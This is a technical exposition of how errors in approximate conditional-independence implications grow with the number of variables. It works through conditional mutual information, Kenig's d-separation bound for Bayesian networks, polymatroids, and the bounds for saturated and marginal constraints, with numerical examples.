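# How errors in approximate conditional-independence reasoning grow with the number of variables

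## What it means for an implied independence to hold approximately

Two random variables A and B are independent if learning the value of one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable C if this holds once C is known, so that p(a,b|c) = p(a|c) · p(b|c) for all values. For example, shoe size and reading ability are correlated among schoolchildren because both rise with age, but they are roughly independent among children of the same age.

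Some statements of this kind imply others. If A is independent of B, and A is independent of C given B, then A is independent of C. Implications like this let a statistician derive many independences from a short list. Database designers use similar constraints, such as the rule that one column of a table determines the value of another. In practice, the starting list usually comes from data. Kenig (2023) notes in *Approximate Implication for Probabilistic Graphical Models* that almost all methods for learning the structure of a probabilistic model from samples rely on independences that hold to a large degree but not exactly. We therefore need to know how far off the conclusion can be when the premises are slightly off.

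### Measuring dependence in bits

"Slightly off" needs a number, and information theory has one. The entropy of a variable X measures how uncertain its value is:

H(X) = Σ p(x) · log(1/p(x)),

with logarithms to base 2, so that the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time has 0.971. For a variable with N possible values, entropy runs from 0, when one value is certain, to log N, when all are equally likely. Several variables together count as one large variable, so H(AB) is the entropy of the pair. The difference H(AB) − H(A), written H(B|A), is the uncertainty about B that remains on average for someone who knows A. It is zero exactly when A fixes B.

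Conditional mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about A that comes from learning B, for someone who already knows C. In terms of entropies:

I(A;B|C) = H(AC) + H(BC) − H(ABC) − H(C).

The conditional mutual information I(A;B|C) is never negative, and it is zero exactly when A and B are independent given C. Its size can therefore serve as the error of the statement "A is independent of B given C". Without C, it becomes the mutual information I(A;B).

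Conditioning can create dependence as well as remove it. If X and Y are independent fair coin tosses and Z records whether they differ, then Y and Z are independent, so I(Y;Z) = 0. But once X is known, Y and Z determine each other, so I(Y;Z|X) = 1 bit. Adding or dropping a condition is therefore never safe without a rule that permits it.

The same error has a second reading, as a KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For two distributions p and q over the same outcomes,

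D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · log(p(x)/q(x)).

The KL divergence from p to q is zero when p and q agree, positive otherwise, and infinite if q gives probability zero to something that p allows. It is 0.0290 bits from the 60% coin to a fair coin and 0.0294 bits in the other direction, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. I(A;B|C) is exactly the KL divergence from the true distribution p(a,b,c) to the factorized one, p(c) · p(a|c) · p(b|c), in which A and B are independent given C. For longer factorizations, the divergence is a sum of such terms. For example, replacing p(a,b,c) with p(a) · p(b) · p(c) gives a divergence of I(A;B) + I(AB;C). The error in a factorization is thus often the same quantity as the error in a list of independences.

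### The chain rule, and a first bound

Nearly all the bounds to come rest on one identity, the chain rule:

I(A;BC) = I(A;B) + I(A;C|B).

The information that B and C together give about A equals the information B gives plus the information C adds once B is known: I(A;BC) = I(A;B) + I(A;C|B). When the right-hand side is written in entropies, H(AB) and H(B) cancel, leaving H(A) + H(BC) − H(ABC), which is the left-hand side.

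Now take the implication from the opening. C alone cannot reveal more about A than B and C do together, so I(A;C) ≤ I(A;BC). Combined with the chain rule this gives

I(A;C) ≤ I(A;B) + I(A;C|B).

If both premises hold exactly, the right side is zero, and so is the left. If they hold only approximately, the conclusion's error is at most the sum of the premises' errors.

Let A be a fair coin toss, and let B and C be the reports of two witnesses, each right 60% of the time, with independent mistakes. Then I(A;B) = 0.0290 bits and I(A;C|B) = 0.0279 bits, because the second report adds slightly less information once the first is known. The bound on I(A;C) is the sum of these, 0.0569 bits, about twice the true value of 0.0290. If C is instead a file containing both reports, the two premises have the same errors as before, but I(A;C) = 0.0569 bits, which meets the bound exactly. The bound therefore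 can't be multiplied by any constant below 1 and still hold for every distribution.

Other steps of reasoning about independence convert in the same way. The standard rules are known as the semi-graphoid rules, and Kenig writes each of them as a statement about errors:

- Symmetry: I(X;Y|Z) = I(Y;X|Z).
- Decomposition, which drops a variable from one side: I(X;Y|Z) ≤ I(X;YW|Z).
- Weak union, which moves a variable from one side into the condition: I(X;Y|WZ) ≤ I(X;YW|Z).
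- Contraction, which merges two statements into one: I(X;YW|Z) = I(X;Y|Z) + I(X;W|YZ).

Symmetry, decomposition, weak union and contraction all follow from the chain rule and the fact that conditional mutual information is never negative. The first three never enlarge an error, and contraction adds the errors of its two premises.

### The error factor

Kenig and Suciu (2018), in *Integrity Constraints Revisited*, give the general definition. An exact implication holds if the conclusion's error is zero whenever all the premises' errors are zero. An approximate implication holds if there is a finite number λ such that, for every distribution in the class under consideration,

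error of the conclusion ≤ λ × (sum of the premises' errors).

Any λ that satisfies this meets their definition, and the smallest such λ is the error factor of the implication. For the implication about A, B and C, it is 1. Each premise can also have its own multiplier, but this changes little because the largest multiplier works as λ for all of them.

An approximate implication always yields the exact one. If the premises' errors are zero, the inequality means the conclusion's error is at most zero, and because errors cannot be negative, it must be zero.

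The converse can fail, because an exact implication concerns only distributions in which the premises hold perfectly and puts no limit on what happens in nearby ones. Kenig and Suciu illustrate this with three numbers x, y and z, where x and z are not negative and y² ≤ x·z. If x is zero, then y must be zero, which is an exact implication. But if z is 1 and x is 0.0001, y can be 0.01, which is a hundred times x. If x is 0.00000001, y can be ten thousand times x. Although y shrinks to zero as x does, no fixed multiple of x always bounds y. Building on earlier work by Kaced and Romashchenko, Kenig and Suciu also show that some exact implications between conditional independences have no finite λ.

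Suciu (2023), in *Applications of Information Inequalities to Database Theory Problems*, writes that in such cases the tiniest violation of a premise may cause an arbitrarily large violation of the conclusion. "Large" must mean large relative to the violation of the premises, because I(A;C) is never more than the entropy of A. If A has N values, the error of "A is independent of C" is at most log N bits.

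### Summed error and worst single error

A factor of 1 means that the conclusion's error is at most the sum of the premises' errors, which can be much larger than any one of them.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, writes the result on a slip, and puts the slip into one of 100 numbered envelopes, picked at random. The other 99 stay empty. Let A be the toss and B₁ to B₁₀₀ the contents of the envelopes, opened in order. The premises are 100 statements, each saying that A is independent of the next envelope given those already open. Every one of them is nearly true. The chance that a particular envelope is the one with the slip is 1 in 100, and only then does opening it reveal the toss, so each premise is off by 0.01 bit. By the chain rule these errors add up exactly:

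I(A; B₁…B₁₀₀) = 100 × 0.01 = 1 bit.

One bit is all the information in a fair coin, so the conclusion that A is independent of the envelopes taken together is as false as it could be, even though no premise is off by more than 0.01 bit. The error factor is still 1.

The bound does not depend on the number of premises when stated in terms of their summed error, but it is n times as large for n premises (100 times here) when stated in terms of the largest single error. A "dimension-free" bound, one in which the number of variables does not appear, may be dimension-free only in terms of the summed error. Which measure matters depends on which error the user controls. A statistical test that accepts every independence with an estimated error below 0.01 bit controls the largest single error, but the sum can grow with each independence it accepts.

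### What could make the error grow

The number of variables can affect the error bound through the conclusion as well as through the list of premises. Repeated use of the chain rule breaks an independence between two groups of variables into statements about single pairs. Two groups of ten give 100 such statements, and n variables in total can give up to n²/4. If the only available argument bounds the error in each statement separately from the same premises, the total bound for two groups of ten counts the errors in those premises 100 times, and the factor multiplying them grows with n. A better argument may bound the sum of the pairwise errors while counting the errors in the premises only once.

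Alphabet size, the number of values a variable can take, limits how large an error can be. The error in an independence that involves a binary variable is at most 1 bit, or 8 bits if that variable has 256 values. Alphabet size does not by itself change the ratio between the errors of the conclusion and the premises. If we take k independent copies of a whole system and treat the k copies of each variable as one variable, the alphabets become much larger, but every entropy is multiplied by k, so the errors of the premises and conclusion grow by the same factor. A finite λ that holds for all distributions also holds for all alphabet sizes. Alphabet size can matter for implications that have no finite λ, and for bounds that are not a multiple of the premises' errors.

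A long derivation can give a large error bound, because each contraction adds errors and the same premise may be used many times, but this bound can be much larger than the actual error. Suppose X is independent of Y and W together given Z, with error ε. Decomposition gives "X independent of Y given Z", with error at most ε. Weak union gives "X independent of W given Y and Z", also with error at most ε. Contraction combines these two into the original statement, now with a bound of 2ε. After ten rounds of this, the bound is 1,024ε, although the statement's error is still ε. The bound grows because each round treats two parts of one error as if each could be the whole error. A derivation therefore gives an upper limit on the error factor, and a different proof of the same conclusion, or a direct calculation from the entropies, may give a much smaller one.

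### Polymatroids

The arguments so far used only the Shannon inequalities and the fact that the entropy of no variables is zero. The Shannon inequalities are that entropy never falls when variables are added, H(U) ≤ H(UV), and that conditional mutual information is never negative. A polymatroid is any assignment of numbers to sets of variables that satisfies these conditions, whether or not the numbers are the entropies of a distribution. A bound that follows from the Shannon inequalities alone holds for every polymatroid, and therefore for every distribution, because every entropy is a polymatroid. Such bounds are also convenient to look for, because a linear program can determine whether a given inequality holds for every polymatroid, in time exponential in the number of variables.

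With three variables or fewer the difference hardly matters. As *Information Inequalities for Five Random Variables* (2025) notes, every such polymatroid is linear, a type that real entropies can approximate as closely as one likes. With four variables a gap opens. Give each of A, B, X and Y the value 2, give every pair the value 3 except the pair AB, which gets 4, and give every larger set the value 4. All the Shannon inequalities hold. X and Y share one bit, since 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, while I(X;Y|A), I(X;Y|B), I(A;B), I(A;Y|X) and I(A;X|Y) are all zero. No distribution behaves like this. Zhang and Yeung proved in 1998, in a result that Suciu sets out in full, that every real entropy satisfies

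I(X;Y) ≤ 2·I(X;Y|A) + I(X;Y|B) + I(A;B) + I(A;Y|X) + I(A;X|Y),

and for the numbers above this would read 1 ≤ 0.

Whether an implied independence holds approximately therefore depends on the class of objects considered. Those five independences imply that X and Y are independent for all probability distributions, with an error factor of at most 2, but the implication fails for some polymatroids even when the premises hold exactly. Any error factor that works for all polymatroids also works for all distributions, but the smallest factor for distributions may be lower, and Shannon's inequalities alone may not be enough to prove it.

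### The question for each case

No general procedure can find the error factor for every implication. Even for exact independence, *Characterizations of Conditional Mutual Independence* (2026) cites a recent proof that no algorithm can decide, for every list of premises and every conclusion over an unlimited number of variables, whether the premises imply the conclusion. Progress comes from restricting the kind of implication. The premises may be the independences that define a Bayesian network, a model drawn as a directed graph, where a graphical test called d-separation identifies further independences. They may all mention every variable, or have no conditioning set. Implications can also be grouped by whether Shannon's inequalities can prove them. Or the premises may describe a natural latent, a variable that accounts for the dependence among many observables and can be recovered from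 them. For each family, the question is whether there is a finite error factor, how large it is, and whether it grows with the number of variables, the size of the alphabet, or the length of the derivation.

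## Bayesian networks: the error does not grow with the derivation

A Bayesian network uses a graph to describe how variables depend on one another. Each variable is a node, arrows link some of the nodes, and no route along the arrows leads back to its start. The nodes with an arrow into a variable are its parents. The joint probability is then a product with one factor per variable:

p(x₁,…,xₙ) = p(x₁ | parents of x₁) · … · p(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

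*Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* (johnswentworth and Lorell, 2023) uses a stock example with five variables: the season, whether it rains, whether a sprinkler runs, whether the pavement is wet, and whether it is slippery. Arrows run from season to rain and sprinkler, from rain and sprinkler to wetness, and from wetness to slipperiness.

To turn the graph into a list of premises, we put the variables in an order where parents come before their children. Each variable is then independent of all the earlier variables that are not its parents, given its parents. Kenig calls this list the recursive basis of the network. For the pavement it contains three statements:

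- The sprinkler is independent of rain, given the season.
- Wetness is independent of the season, given rain and sprinkler.
- Slipperiness is independent of season, rain and sprinkler together, given wetness.

Season and rain add nothing to the list, because neither has an earlier variable that isn't its parent.

### d-separation

The list implies further independences. For example, the season is independent of slipperiness given rain and sprinkler, although no premise says so. A test called d-separation finds such statements from the graph alone. It looks at trails, which are routes that may follow arrows in either direction. A node on a trail is a collider if both of the trail's arrows at that node point into it. A set of variables C blocks a trail if at least one of these holds:

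- The trail passes through a member of C that is not a collider on it.
- The trail passes through a collider, and C contains neither the collider nor anything that can be reached from it along the arrows.

C d-separates A from B if it blocks every trail between them.

Rain and sprinkler together block every trail from the season to slipperiness, so the independence above holds. The season alone d-separates rain from the sprinkler, because it blocks the trail through the season and the collider at wetness blocks the other trail. But if we know both the season and that the pavement is slippery, the trail through wetness opens, and learning that it didn't rain makes it more likely that the sprinkler ran.

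d-separation finds exactly the independences that the recursive basis implies, as earlier work cited by Kenig established. If C doesn't d-separate A from B, some distribution satisfies all the premises and still violates the conclusion, so no error factor can exist. Only the d-separated statements remain to be bounded.

### The bound

Write eᵢ for the error of the premise about Xᵢ, that is, the conditional mutual information between Xᵢ and its earlier non-parents given its parents. Kenig (2021), in *Approximate Implication with d-Separation*, proved that whenever C d-separates A from B,

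I(A;B|C) ≤ e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ.

The error factor is therefore at most 1 for every Bayesian network. If the three premises about the pavement are off by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 bits, any independence they imply is off by at most 0.06 bits. This bound is not guaranteed for Markov networks, which use graphs without arrows.

Often only some of the premises affect the bound. If a variable has no children and the conclusion doesn't mention it, we can delete it without affecting the rest of the network. Repeating this leaves only the variables in A, B and C and their ancestors (the nodes from which arrows lead to them), so the bound needs only the errors of these variables. "The sprinkler is independent of rain given the season" is reliable if its own premise is accurate, however badly the network describes wet pavements. In a network of a thousand variables, if the conclusion's variables and their ancestors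 number twenty, the bound includes at most twenty errors.

The premises are demanding because each concerns a variable and all its earlier non-parents together, so tests on pairs of variables can't replace them. Suppose X and Y are independent fair coin tosses, Z records whether they differ, and someone draws a network with no arrows between the three. Every pairwise test passes, but the premise about Z is that it is independent of X and Y together, which is off by one bit of mutual information.

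### The summed error is one divergence

Let P be the true distribution, and let Q be the network's factorization, filled in with P's own conditional probabilities:

Q(x₁,…,xₙ) = p(x₁ | parents of x₁) · … · p(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

Any distribution can be written as a product in which each variable depends on everything before it, so P is the product of the factors p(xᵢ | x₁,…,xᵢ₋₁). In the KL divergence from P to Q, the logarithm turns the ratio of the two products into a sum:

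D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ (average over P of log [p(xᵢ | x₁,…,xᵢ₋₁) / p(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)]).

The i-th average measures how much the earlier non-parents add to what the parents tell about Xᵢ, and this is exactly eᵢ. Hence

D(P‖Q) = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, define a graph's error as D(P‖Q) and split it into one term per variable in the same way. Another order of the variables can give different premises with different errors, but the sum is the same for every order that puts parents before children, because Q depends only on the graph and on P.

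### A short proof

The identity gives a quick proof of Kenig's bound. It starts from the fact that I(A;B|C) is the smallest KL divergence from P, restricted to A, B and C, to any distribution in which A and B are independent given C. To see this, take any such distribution R. Its probabilities have the form r(c) · r(a|c) · r(b|c), and the divergence splits into four parts:

D(P‖R) = I(A;B|C) + D(p(c)‖r(c)) + D(p(a|c)‖r(a|c)) + D(p(b|c)‖r(b|c)),

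where the last two are averages over c. No part is negative. The last three vanish when R uses P's own probabilities, which leaves I(A;B|C) as the minimum. *Approximate quantum Markov chains* (2018) gives this identity, and Ibinson, Linden and Winter (2006), in *Robustness of quantum Markov chains*, already described it as known. They proved that it fails for quantum states, where the corresponding minimum can be much larger than the conditional mutual information.

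The network's factorization Q satisfies all the premises exactly. If C d-separates A from B, then A and B are exactly independent given C under Q. The marginal of Q on A, B and C is therefore one of the distributions over which the minimum is taken, so its divergence is at least I(A;B|C).

Restricting both distributions to A, B and C cannot raise the divergence between them. D(P‖Q) equals the divergence on A, B and C plus the average divergence of the remaining variables once A, B and C are known, and this second part is never negative. Writing P_ABC and Q_ABC for the restricted distributions, we get

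I(A;B|C) ≤ D(P_ABC‖Q_ABC) ≤ D(P‖Q) = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ.

*Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* claims that an independence statement implied by d-separation holds with an error no greater than the whole graph's, and leaves the proof as an exercise. The argument here follows the post's hint, a rule called Factorization Transfer: if Q fits a graph exactly and D(P‖Q) is at most ε, then P fits the same graph with an error of at most ε.

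Wentworth and Lorell prove Factorization Transfer in full and derive a more general rule from it. If every distribution that fits one graph exactly also fits a second graph exactly, the second graph's error is never larger than the first's. Kenig's bound is the special case in which the second graph orders the variables with those in C first, then those in A and B, then all the others. This graph has an arrow from every variable to every later one, except between variables in A and variables in B. A distribution fits it exactly if and only if A and B are independent given C, and its error is I(A;B|C).

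### Kenig's proof

Kenig's own argument doesn't use KL divergence. In the simplified 2023 version, Kenig removes variables one at a time, starting with the last, Xₙ, which appears only in its own premise. If the conclusion doesn't contain Xₙ, the other premises imply the conclusion, and the bound for n − 1 variables applies.

The main case has Xₙ on one side of the conclusion, as in "A and Xₙ are independent of B given C". Let Z be the parents of Xₙ that are in neither A nor C. A and C together must d-separate B from Z, because an open trail from B to a parent of Xₙ would continue along the arrow into Xₙ. Adding Z to the side with A and Xₙ therefore gives another implied independence, whose error is at least as large as the original one. The chain rule splits it:

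I(AZXₙ;B|C) = I(AZ;B|C) + I(Xₙ;B|ACZ).

The term I(AZ;B|C) involves only variables before Xₙ, so it is at most e₁ + … + eₙ₋₁. The term I(Xₙ;B|ACZ) is at most eₙ. Kenig uses each premise once by adding Z to the conclusion before splitting it. Without Z, the proof might have needed the earlier premises for both terms.

When Xₙ is in the condition instead, the conclusion has the form "A is independent of B given C and Xₙ". Kenig shows that C then d-separates Xₙ from A or from B, so Xₙ can move from the condition to one side. This move cannot lower the error, so the bound from the main case still applies.

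The short proof needs an actual probability distribution, because KL divergence compares probabilities. Kenig's more general proof uses only the chain rule and the Shannon inequalities, so its bound also holds for every polymatroid.

In the 2021 paper, Kenig used information diagrams, which resemble Venn diagrams and assign a number to each overlap between variables. Kenig claimed there that the bound holds whenever the implication holds for all polymatroids whose diagrams have no negative regions. This claim is broader than the 2023 theorem, and it is false. The coin tosses X and Y, now with arrows from both to Z, are a counterexample. The only premise is that X and Y are independent. In a diagram without negative regions, I(X;Y) = 0 forces I(X;Y|Z) = 0, because I(X;Y|Z) is one part of I(X;Y). But for the coin tosses, I(X;Y) is 0 and I(X;Y|Z) is 1 bit. The 2023 theorem avoids this by requiring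 the implication to hold for all polymatroids. The counterexample does not affect the bound for d-separated statements.

### A chain of 101 variables

The bound does not depend on the length of the derivation, though that length can matter a great deal when deriving the conclusion rule by rule and adding up the errors.

Consider a chain X₁ → X₂ → … → X₁₀₁. For each Xⱼ from X₃ on, the premise is that Xⱼ is independent of X₁,…,Xⱼ₋₂ given Xⱼ₋₁. Suppose each of these 99 premises is off by ε. The conclusion is that the first fifty variables are independent of the last fifty given the middle one, X₅₁.

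One derivation uses the chain rule to split the conclusion into 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairwise terms of the form I(Xᵢ;Xⱼ|Xᵢ₊₁…Xⱼ₋₁). Each term follows from the premise about Xⱼ by decomposition and weak union, so each is at most ε and their sum is at most 2,500ε. This derivation counts the premise about X₁₀₁ fifty times, once for each of the first fifty variables.

Kenig's theorem gives a bound of 99ε without any derivation, but a more careful use of the chain rule gives 50ε. If we split up only the last fifty variables, we get 50 terms of the form I(X₁…X₅₀;Xⱼ|X₅₁…Xⱼ₋₁), and a single premise bounds each term by ε. The theorem's bound is larger because it includes the premises about X₃ to X₅₁, which this conclusion doesn't need. The theorem guarantees that no premise counts more than once, but a good derivation may be able to leave some out.

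Reversing the chain shows how quickly the bound grows when the same errors are counted repeatedly. The reversed network's premises are that each Xᵢ is independent of Xᵢ₊₂,…,X₁₀₁ given Xᵢ₊₁. Deriving the premise about X₁ takes all 99 of the original premises, the one about X₂ takes 98, and so on down to 1, so the bounds add up to 4,950ε. Reversing the chain again by the same method gives back the original list, but the bound on its summed error is now 328,350ε.

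The true sum is 99ε at every stage. johnswentworth and Lorell prove that a chain's KL divergence is the same wherever in the chain the arrows start. The 328,350 comes entirely from how the derivation tallies the errors.

Keeping a separate error for each variable avoids some of this. The same post has a "Frankenstein rule" for combining several graphs that all fit one distribution and share an ordering of the variables. The new graph takes each variable's parents from any one of the old graphs. A simple bound on its error is the sum of the old graphs' total errors. The finer bound adds only each variable's error term from the graph that supplied its parents.

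### Growth in the worst single error

Kenig's bound is relative to the summed error, so if no premise is off by more than ε, it guarantees only that the conclusion is off by at most nε. Kenig gives a family of networks in which the summed bound is exact. X₁ has no arrows, and each of the variables X₂,…,Xₙ has arrows to all the later ones. The premises are that X₁ is independent of each Xᵢ given X₂,…,Xᵢ₋₁, and the conclusion is that X₁ is independent of all the others together. By the chain rule,

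I(X₁;X₂…Xₙ) = I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁;X₃|X₂) + … + I(X₁;Xₙ|X₂…Xₙ₋₁).

The conclusion's error equals the sum of the premises' errors for every distribution, so no factor below 1 could work for all Bayesian networks.

The terms in this sum need not shrink as the list gets longer. Let Y take the place of X₁, and let it consist of n independent fair coin tosses. Let X₁,…,Xₙ now be reports on these tosses, where Xᵢ concerns only toss i and is right 60% of the time. Each report shares ε = 0.029 bits with its own toss and nothing with the other tosses or reports. Every premise is therefore off by ε, and

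I(Y;X₁…Xₙ) = nε.

For 100 reports this is 2.9 bits, and for 1,000 it is 29. A better proof could not remove the factor of n, because the reports contain that much information about Y.

Someone who wants every implied independence to hold within 0.01 bits must therefore keep the summed error below 0.01 bits, or 0.0001 bits per premise if 100 premises have equal error. Pinsker's inequality, which *Approximate quantum Markov chains* uses for the same purpose, converts a bound on divergence into a bound on differences in probability. If D(P‖Q) is at most 0.01 bits, P and Q differ by at most 6 percentage points on the probability of any event. This bound grows with the square root of the divergence, so 100 times as many premises, each with the same error, make it at most 10 times as large.

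### One bit instead of n

In the example with n tosses, the error can keep growing only because Y has 2ⁿ possible values. If Y is a single coin toss, I(Y;X₁…Xₙ) cannot exceed 1 bit. When 100 witnesses report on the same toss, each report adds a smaller error than the one before, as with two witnesses, and the errors add up to less than 1 bit however many witnesses there are.

The error can still grow linearly below this ceiling. The example of the coin toss hidden in one of 100 envelopes, where equal errors added up to the full bit, belongs to Kenig's family, with the toss as X₁. If Y is binary and every premise has an error of 0.029 bits, the list can have at most 34 premises, because the total cannot exceed 1 bit. The alphabet size limits how many premises of this family can fail by a given amount at the same time, but it does not affect the error factor, which is 1 whether Y has two values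 or 2ⁿ.

In other networks the summed error can exceed the ceiling. Suppose the network for the single toss and its 100 reports has no arrows. The premises are then that each report is independent of the toss and all earlier reports together, and each premise is off by 0.029 bits. These errors sum to 2.9 bits, but the conclusion that the toss is independent of the reports is off by at most 1 bit. The remaining 1.9 bits or more are the reports' total correlation, which measures their dependence on one another. For a variable with N values, the error in the conclusion is at most the smaller of the summed error and log N.

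## Constraints that mention every variable, or have no conditioning set: a factor between 1 and n/2

The premises of a Bayesian network follow an ordering of the variables, and the error in any independence they imply is at most the sum of their own errors. Two other families of premises need no ordering. A saturated statement mentions every variable, so "A is independent of B given C" is saturated if A, B and C together contain all n variables. A marginal statement, such as "A is independent of B", has no conditioning set and may leave variables out. For both families, the error in any implied independence is at most n/2 times the summed error of the premises, though the true factor may be as low as 1.

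### Tables that split without loss

Saturated statements have a counterpart in databases. Consider a table of courses, teachers and books:

| Course | Teacher | Book |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | Ann | Red |
| Algebra | Ann | Blue |
| Algebra | Ben | Red |
| Algebra | Ben | Blue |
| Logic | Cara | Green |

For each course, the table lists every combination of its teachers and its books, so we can store it as two smaller tables, one of courses and teachers and one of courses and books. Joining them on the course gives back the same five rows. In database theory, this is a multivalued dependency. In general, a table with columns X, Y and Z splits into XY and XZ without loss if, for any two rows that agree on X, it also contains a row with that X, the Y of one and the Z of the other.

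A functional dependency X → Y means that any two rows that agree on X also agree on Y. In the example, the teacher determines the course, but not vice versa.

Both kinds of dependency become statements about information if we draw a row uniformly at random. As Kenig and Suciu recount, Lee showed in 1987 that the table splits into XY and XZ without loss exactly when I(Y;Z|X) = 0, and that X → Y holds exactly when H(Y|X) = 0. Since H(Y|X) = I(Y;Y|X), a functional dependency is the conditional independence of Y from itself given X. *Quantifying the Loss of Acyclic Join Dependencies* (2022) describes Lee's extension of the measure to tables that split into more than two parts.

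If the row for Algebra, Ben and Blue is missing, joining the two smaller tables brings it back, so the joined table has five rows instead of four. The error I(Teacher;Book|Course) is now 0.19 bits. The uniform distribution over the joined table satisfies the independence exactly, and its divergence from the original is log(5/4) = 0.32 bits. The conditional mutual information is the smallest divergence from the original among all distributions that satisfy the independence, so it cannot be larger than this. By the same argument, an error of c bits means the joined table has at least 2ᶜ times as many rows as the original.

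Kenig and Suciu give a similar interpretation for keys, which are sets of columns X that should determine all the others. If the other columns have an entropy of c bits given X, then deleting at most 2ᶜ − 1 rows per distinct value of X, on average, makes X a key. With 1,000 distinct values and an error of c = 0.1 bits, that is at most 71 rows.

The link between splitting and independence holds only if the statement mentions every column. Kenig and Suciu give a table with the rows (a,c,e), (b,c,e), (a,d,e), (b,d,e) and (b,d,f). The first two columns contain every combination of a or b with c or d, so on their own they split without loss. But b and d occur together in two rows, so the first column is a in 2/5 of all rows and in 1/2 of the rows with c. The two columns are therefore dependent, with mutual information of 0.02 bits.

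### A test with two rows

Tables with two rows, each with probability 1/2, are enough to check whether saturated premises imply a conclusion. In such a table, a group of columns has entropy 0 if the two rows agree on all of them, and 1 bit otherwise. The statement "Y is independent of Z given X" is therefore off by 1 bit if the rows agree on all of X but differ somewhere in Y and somewhere in Z. Otherwise it holds exactly.

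An implication passes the test if every two-row table that violates the conclusion also violates at least one premise. Whether a table violates a constraint depends only on U, so n columns give 2ⁿ − 1 cases to check, or 1,048,575 for n = 20.

An implication that fails the test is false, because a two-row table is a probability distribution. Kenig and Suciu prove that if the premises are saturated statements or functional dependencies, an implication that passes holds for every distribution, and even for every polymatroid. Sagiv, Delobel, Parker and Fagin had proved the corresponding fact about database dependencies in 1981. So an implication between functional and multivalued dependencies holds for tables exactly when its information-theoretic version holds for distributions.

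Two-row tables also appear in more recent work on exact implication. One proof in *Characterizations of Conditional Mutual Independence* refutes an implication by letting one variable be random and holding the others constant. If the random variable is a fair coin, the distribution is a two-row table whose rows differ in one column.

The test does not work for marginal premises. For example, it passes the false claim that if X is independent of Y and of Z, then X is independent of the pair (Y, Z). The claim passes because two rows that differ in X and in (Y, Z) must differ in Y or in Z, which violates one of the premises. But in the earlier example of two coin tosses, where X records whether the tosses Y and Z differ, X is independent of each toss and yet I(X;YZ) = 1 bit. The test misses this counterexample because the distribution has four equally likely outcomes, which no two-row table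 can reproduce.

### Two single variables: a factor of 1

Suppose saturated premises imply that x is independent of y given Z, where x and y are single variables and Z is a set. Kenig and Suciu prove that

I(x;y|Z) ≤ the summed error of the premises.

The proof is by induction on the number of variables outside Z. Consider a table with two rows that agree on Z and nowhere else. It violates the conclusion, so it violates some premise, say "A is independent of B given C". Then C lies inside Z, while A and B each contain a variable outside Z. Since the premise mentions every variable and neither x nor y is in C, each of them is in A or B.

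If x is in A and y is in B, then decomposition and weak union give I(x;y|Z) ≤ I(A;B|C), so a single premise completes the proof. This condition always holds in the base case of the induction, where x and y are the only variables outside Z.

If x and y are on the same side, say in A, then B contains some other variable u outside Z. Adding u to the conclusion can only raise its error, and the chain rule splits the result:

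I(x;y|Z) ≤ I(x;uy|Z) = I(x;u|Z) + I(x;y|uZ).

The proof splits the premise in a matching way. Write S for the variables of B that are in Z, and B′ for those that are neither u nor in Z. Then

I(A;B|C) = I(A;uS|C) + I(A;B′|uSC).

Decomposition and weak union again give I(A;uS|C) ≥ I(x;u|Z). We still have to bound I(x;y|uZ) using the remaining quantities, which are I(A;B′|uSC) and the errors of the other premises.

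The original premises imply that x is independent of y given u and Z, because the chosen premise makes x and y together independent of u given Z, and combining this with the original conclusion makes x independent of u and y together given Z. The leftover premises are still enough to imply this new conclusion. In a two-row table that violates it, the rows agree on u and Z, and therefore on all of uS. I(A;uS|C) is then zero, so the violated premise must be among the leftovers. The new conclusion has one fewer variable outside its conditioning set, so the induction applies.

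The smallest case with a split has three variables. If x and y together are independent of u, and x is independent of y given u, then x is independent of y. The argument gives

I(x;y) ≤ I(x;u) + I(x;y|u) ≤ I(xy;u) + I(x;y|u).

The factor stays at 1 however many rounds the induction takes, because the proof never uses the same part of a premise's error twice. The proof also covers premises that are functional dependencies. Two saturated terms with the same total error can replace the dependency X → Y, because H(Y|X) = I(Y;W|X) + H(Y|XW) when W contains all the variables outside X and Y.

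### From n²/4 to n/2

Kenig and Suciu use the chain rule to split a conclusion about sets of variables, "A is independent of B given C", into |A|·|B| statements about single variables, where |A| is the number of variables in A. The error of each statement is at most the sum of the premises' errors, so the factor is at most |A|·|B|, which is at most n²/4.

Kenig's 2023 paper uses fewer pieces because it proves a factor of 1 for larger pieces, in which a single variable a is independent of a set B given C. The proof resembles the one for two single variables. Some premise "X is independent of Y given Z" has Z inside C, while X and Y each contain a variable outside C. Suppose a is in X.

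- If some of B lies in Y, call that part B₁ and the rest B₂. The chain rule gives I(a;B|C) = I(a;B₁|C) + I(a;B₂|B₁C). Part of the premise's error bounds I(a;B₁|C). The rest of its error, together with the other premises, bounds I(a;B₂|B₁C) by induction, because the condition has grown.
- If all of B lies in X with a, let Y′ be the variables of Y outside C. Then I(a;B|C) ≤ I(aY′;B|C) = I(Y′;B|C) + I(a;B|Y′C). The premise bounds I(Y′;B|C), and the other premises bound I(a;B|Y′C) by induction.

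Only one side of a general conclusion then needs splitting, and we can choose the smaller one. If A contains a₁ to a_k, then

I(A;B|C) = I(a₁;B|C) + I(a₂;B|a₁C) + … + I(a_k;B|a₁…a_{k−1}C),

and each of the k terms is at most the summed error of the premises. The factor is therefore at most min(|A|,|B|), the size of the smaller side. This is never more than n/2, because A and B together contain at most n variables.

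The table compares the largest possible values of these bounds with the factor of 1 that might hold in general.

| Variables | Splitting both sides | Splitting the smaller side | If the factor is always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 2,500 | 50 | 1 |

With 20 variables and a summed premise error of 0.01 bits, two groups of ten are independent to within 1 bit by the older bound and 0.1 bits by the newer one. If the factor is 1, they are independent to within 0.01 bits. In a table with 20 binary columns, two groups of ten can share up to 10 bits, so even the older bound is useful at this premise error. At a summed error of 0.1 bits, the older bound is useless because it reaches that 10-bit maximum.

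The improvement is largest when A and B differ greatly in size. For one variable against nineteen, the bound falls from 19 to 1. A larger conditioning set C in the conclusion also limits the factor, because it leaves fewer variables for A and B. If C contains ten of the 20 variables, the smaller of A and B has at most five, so the factor is at most 5.

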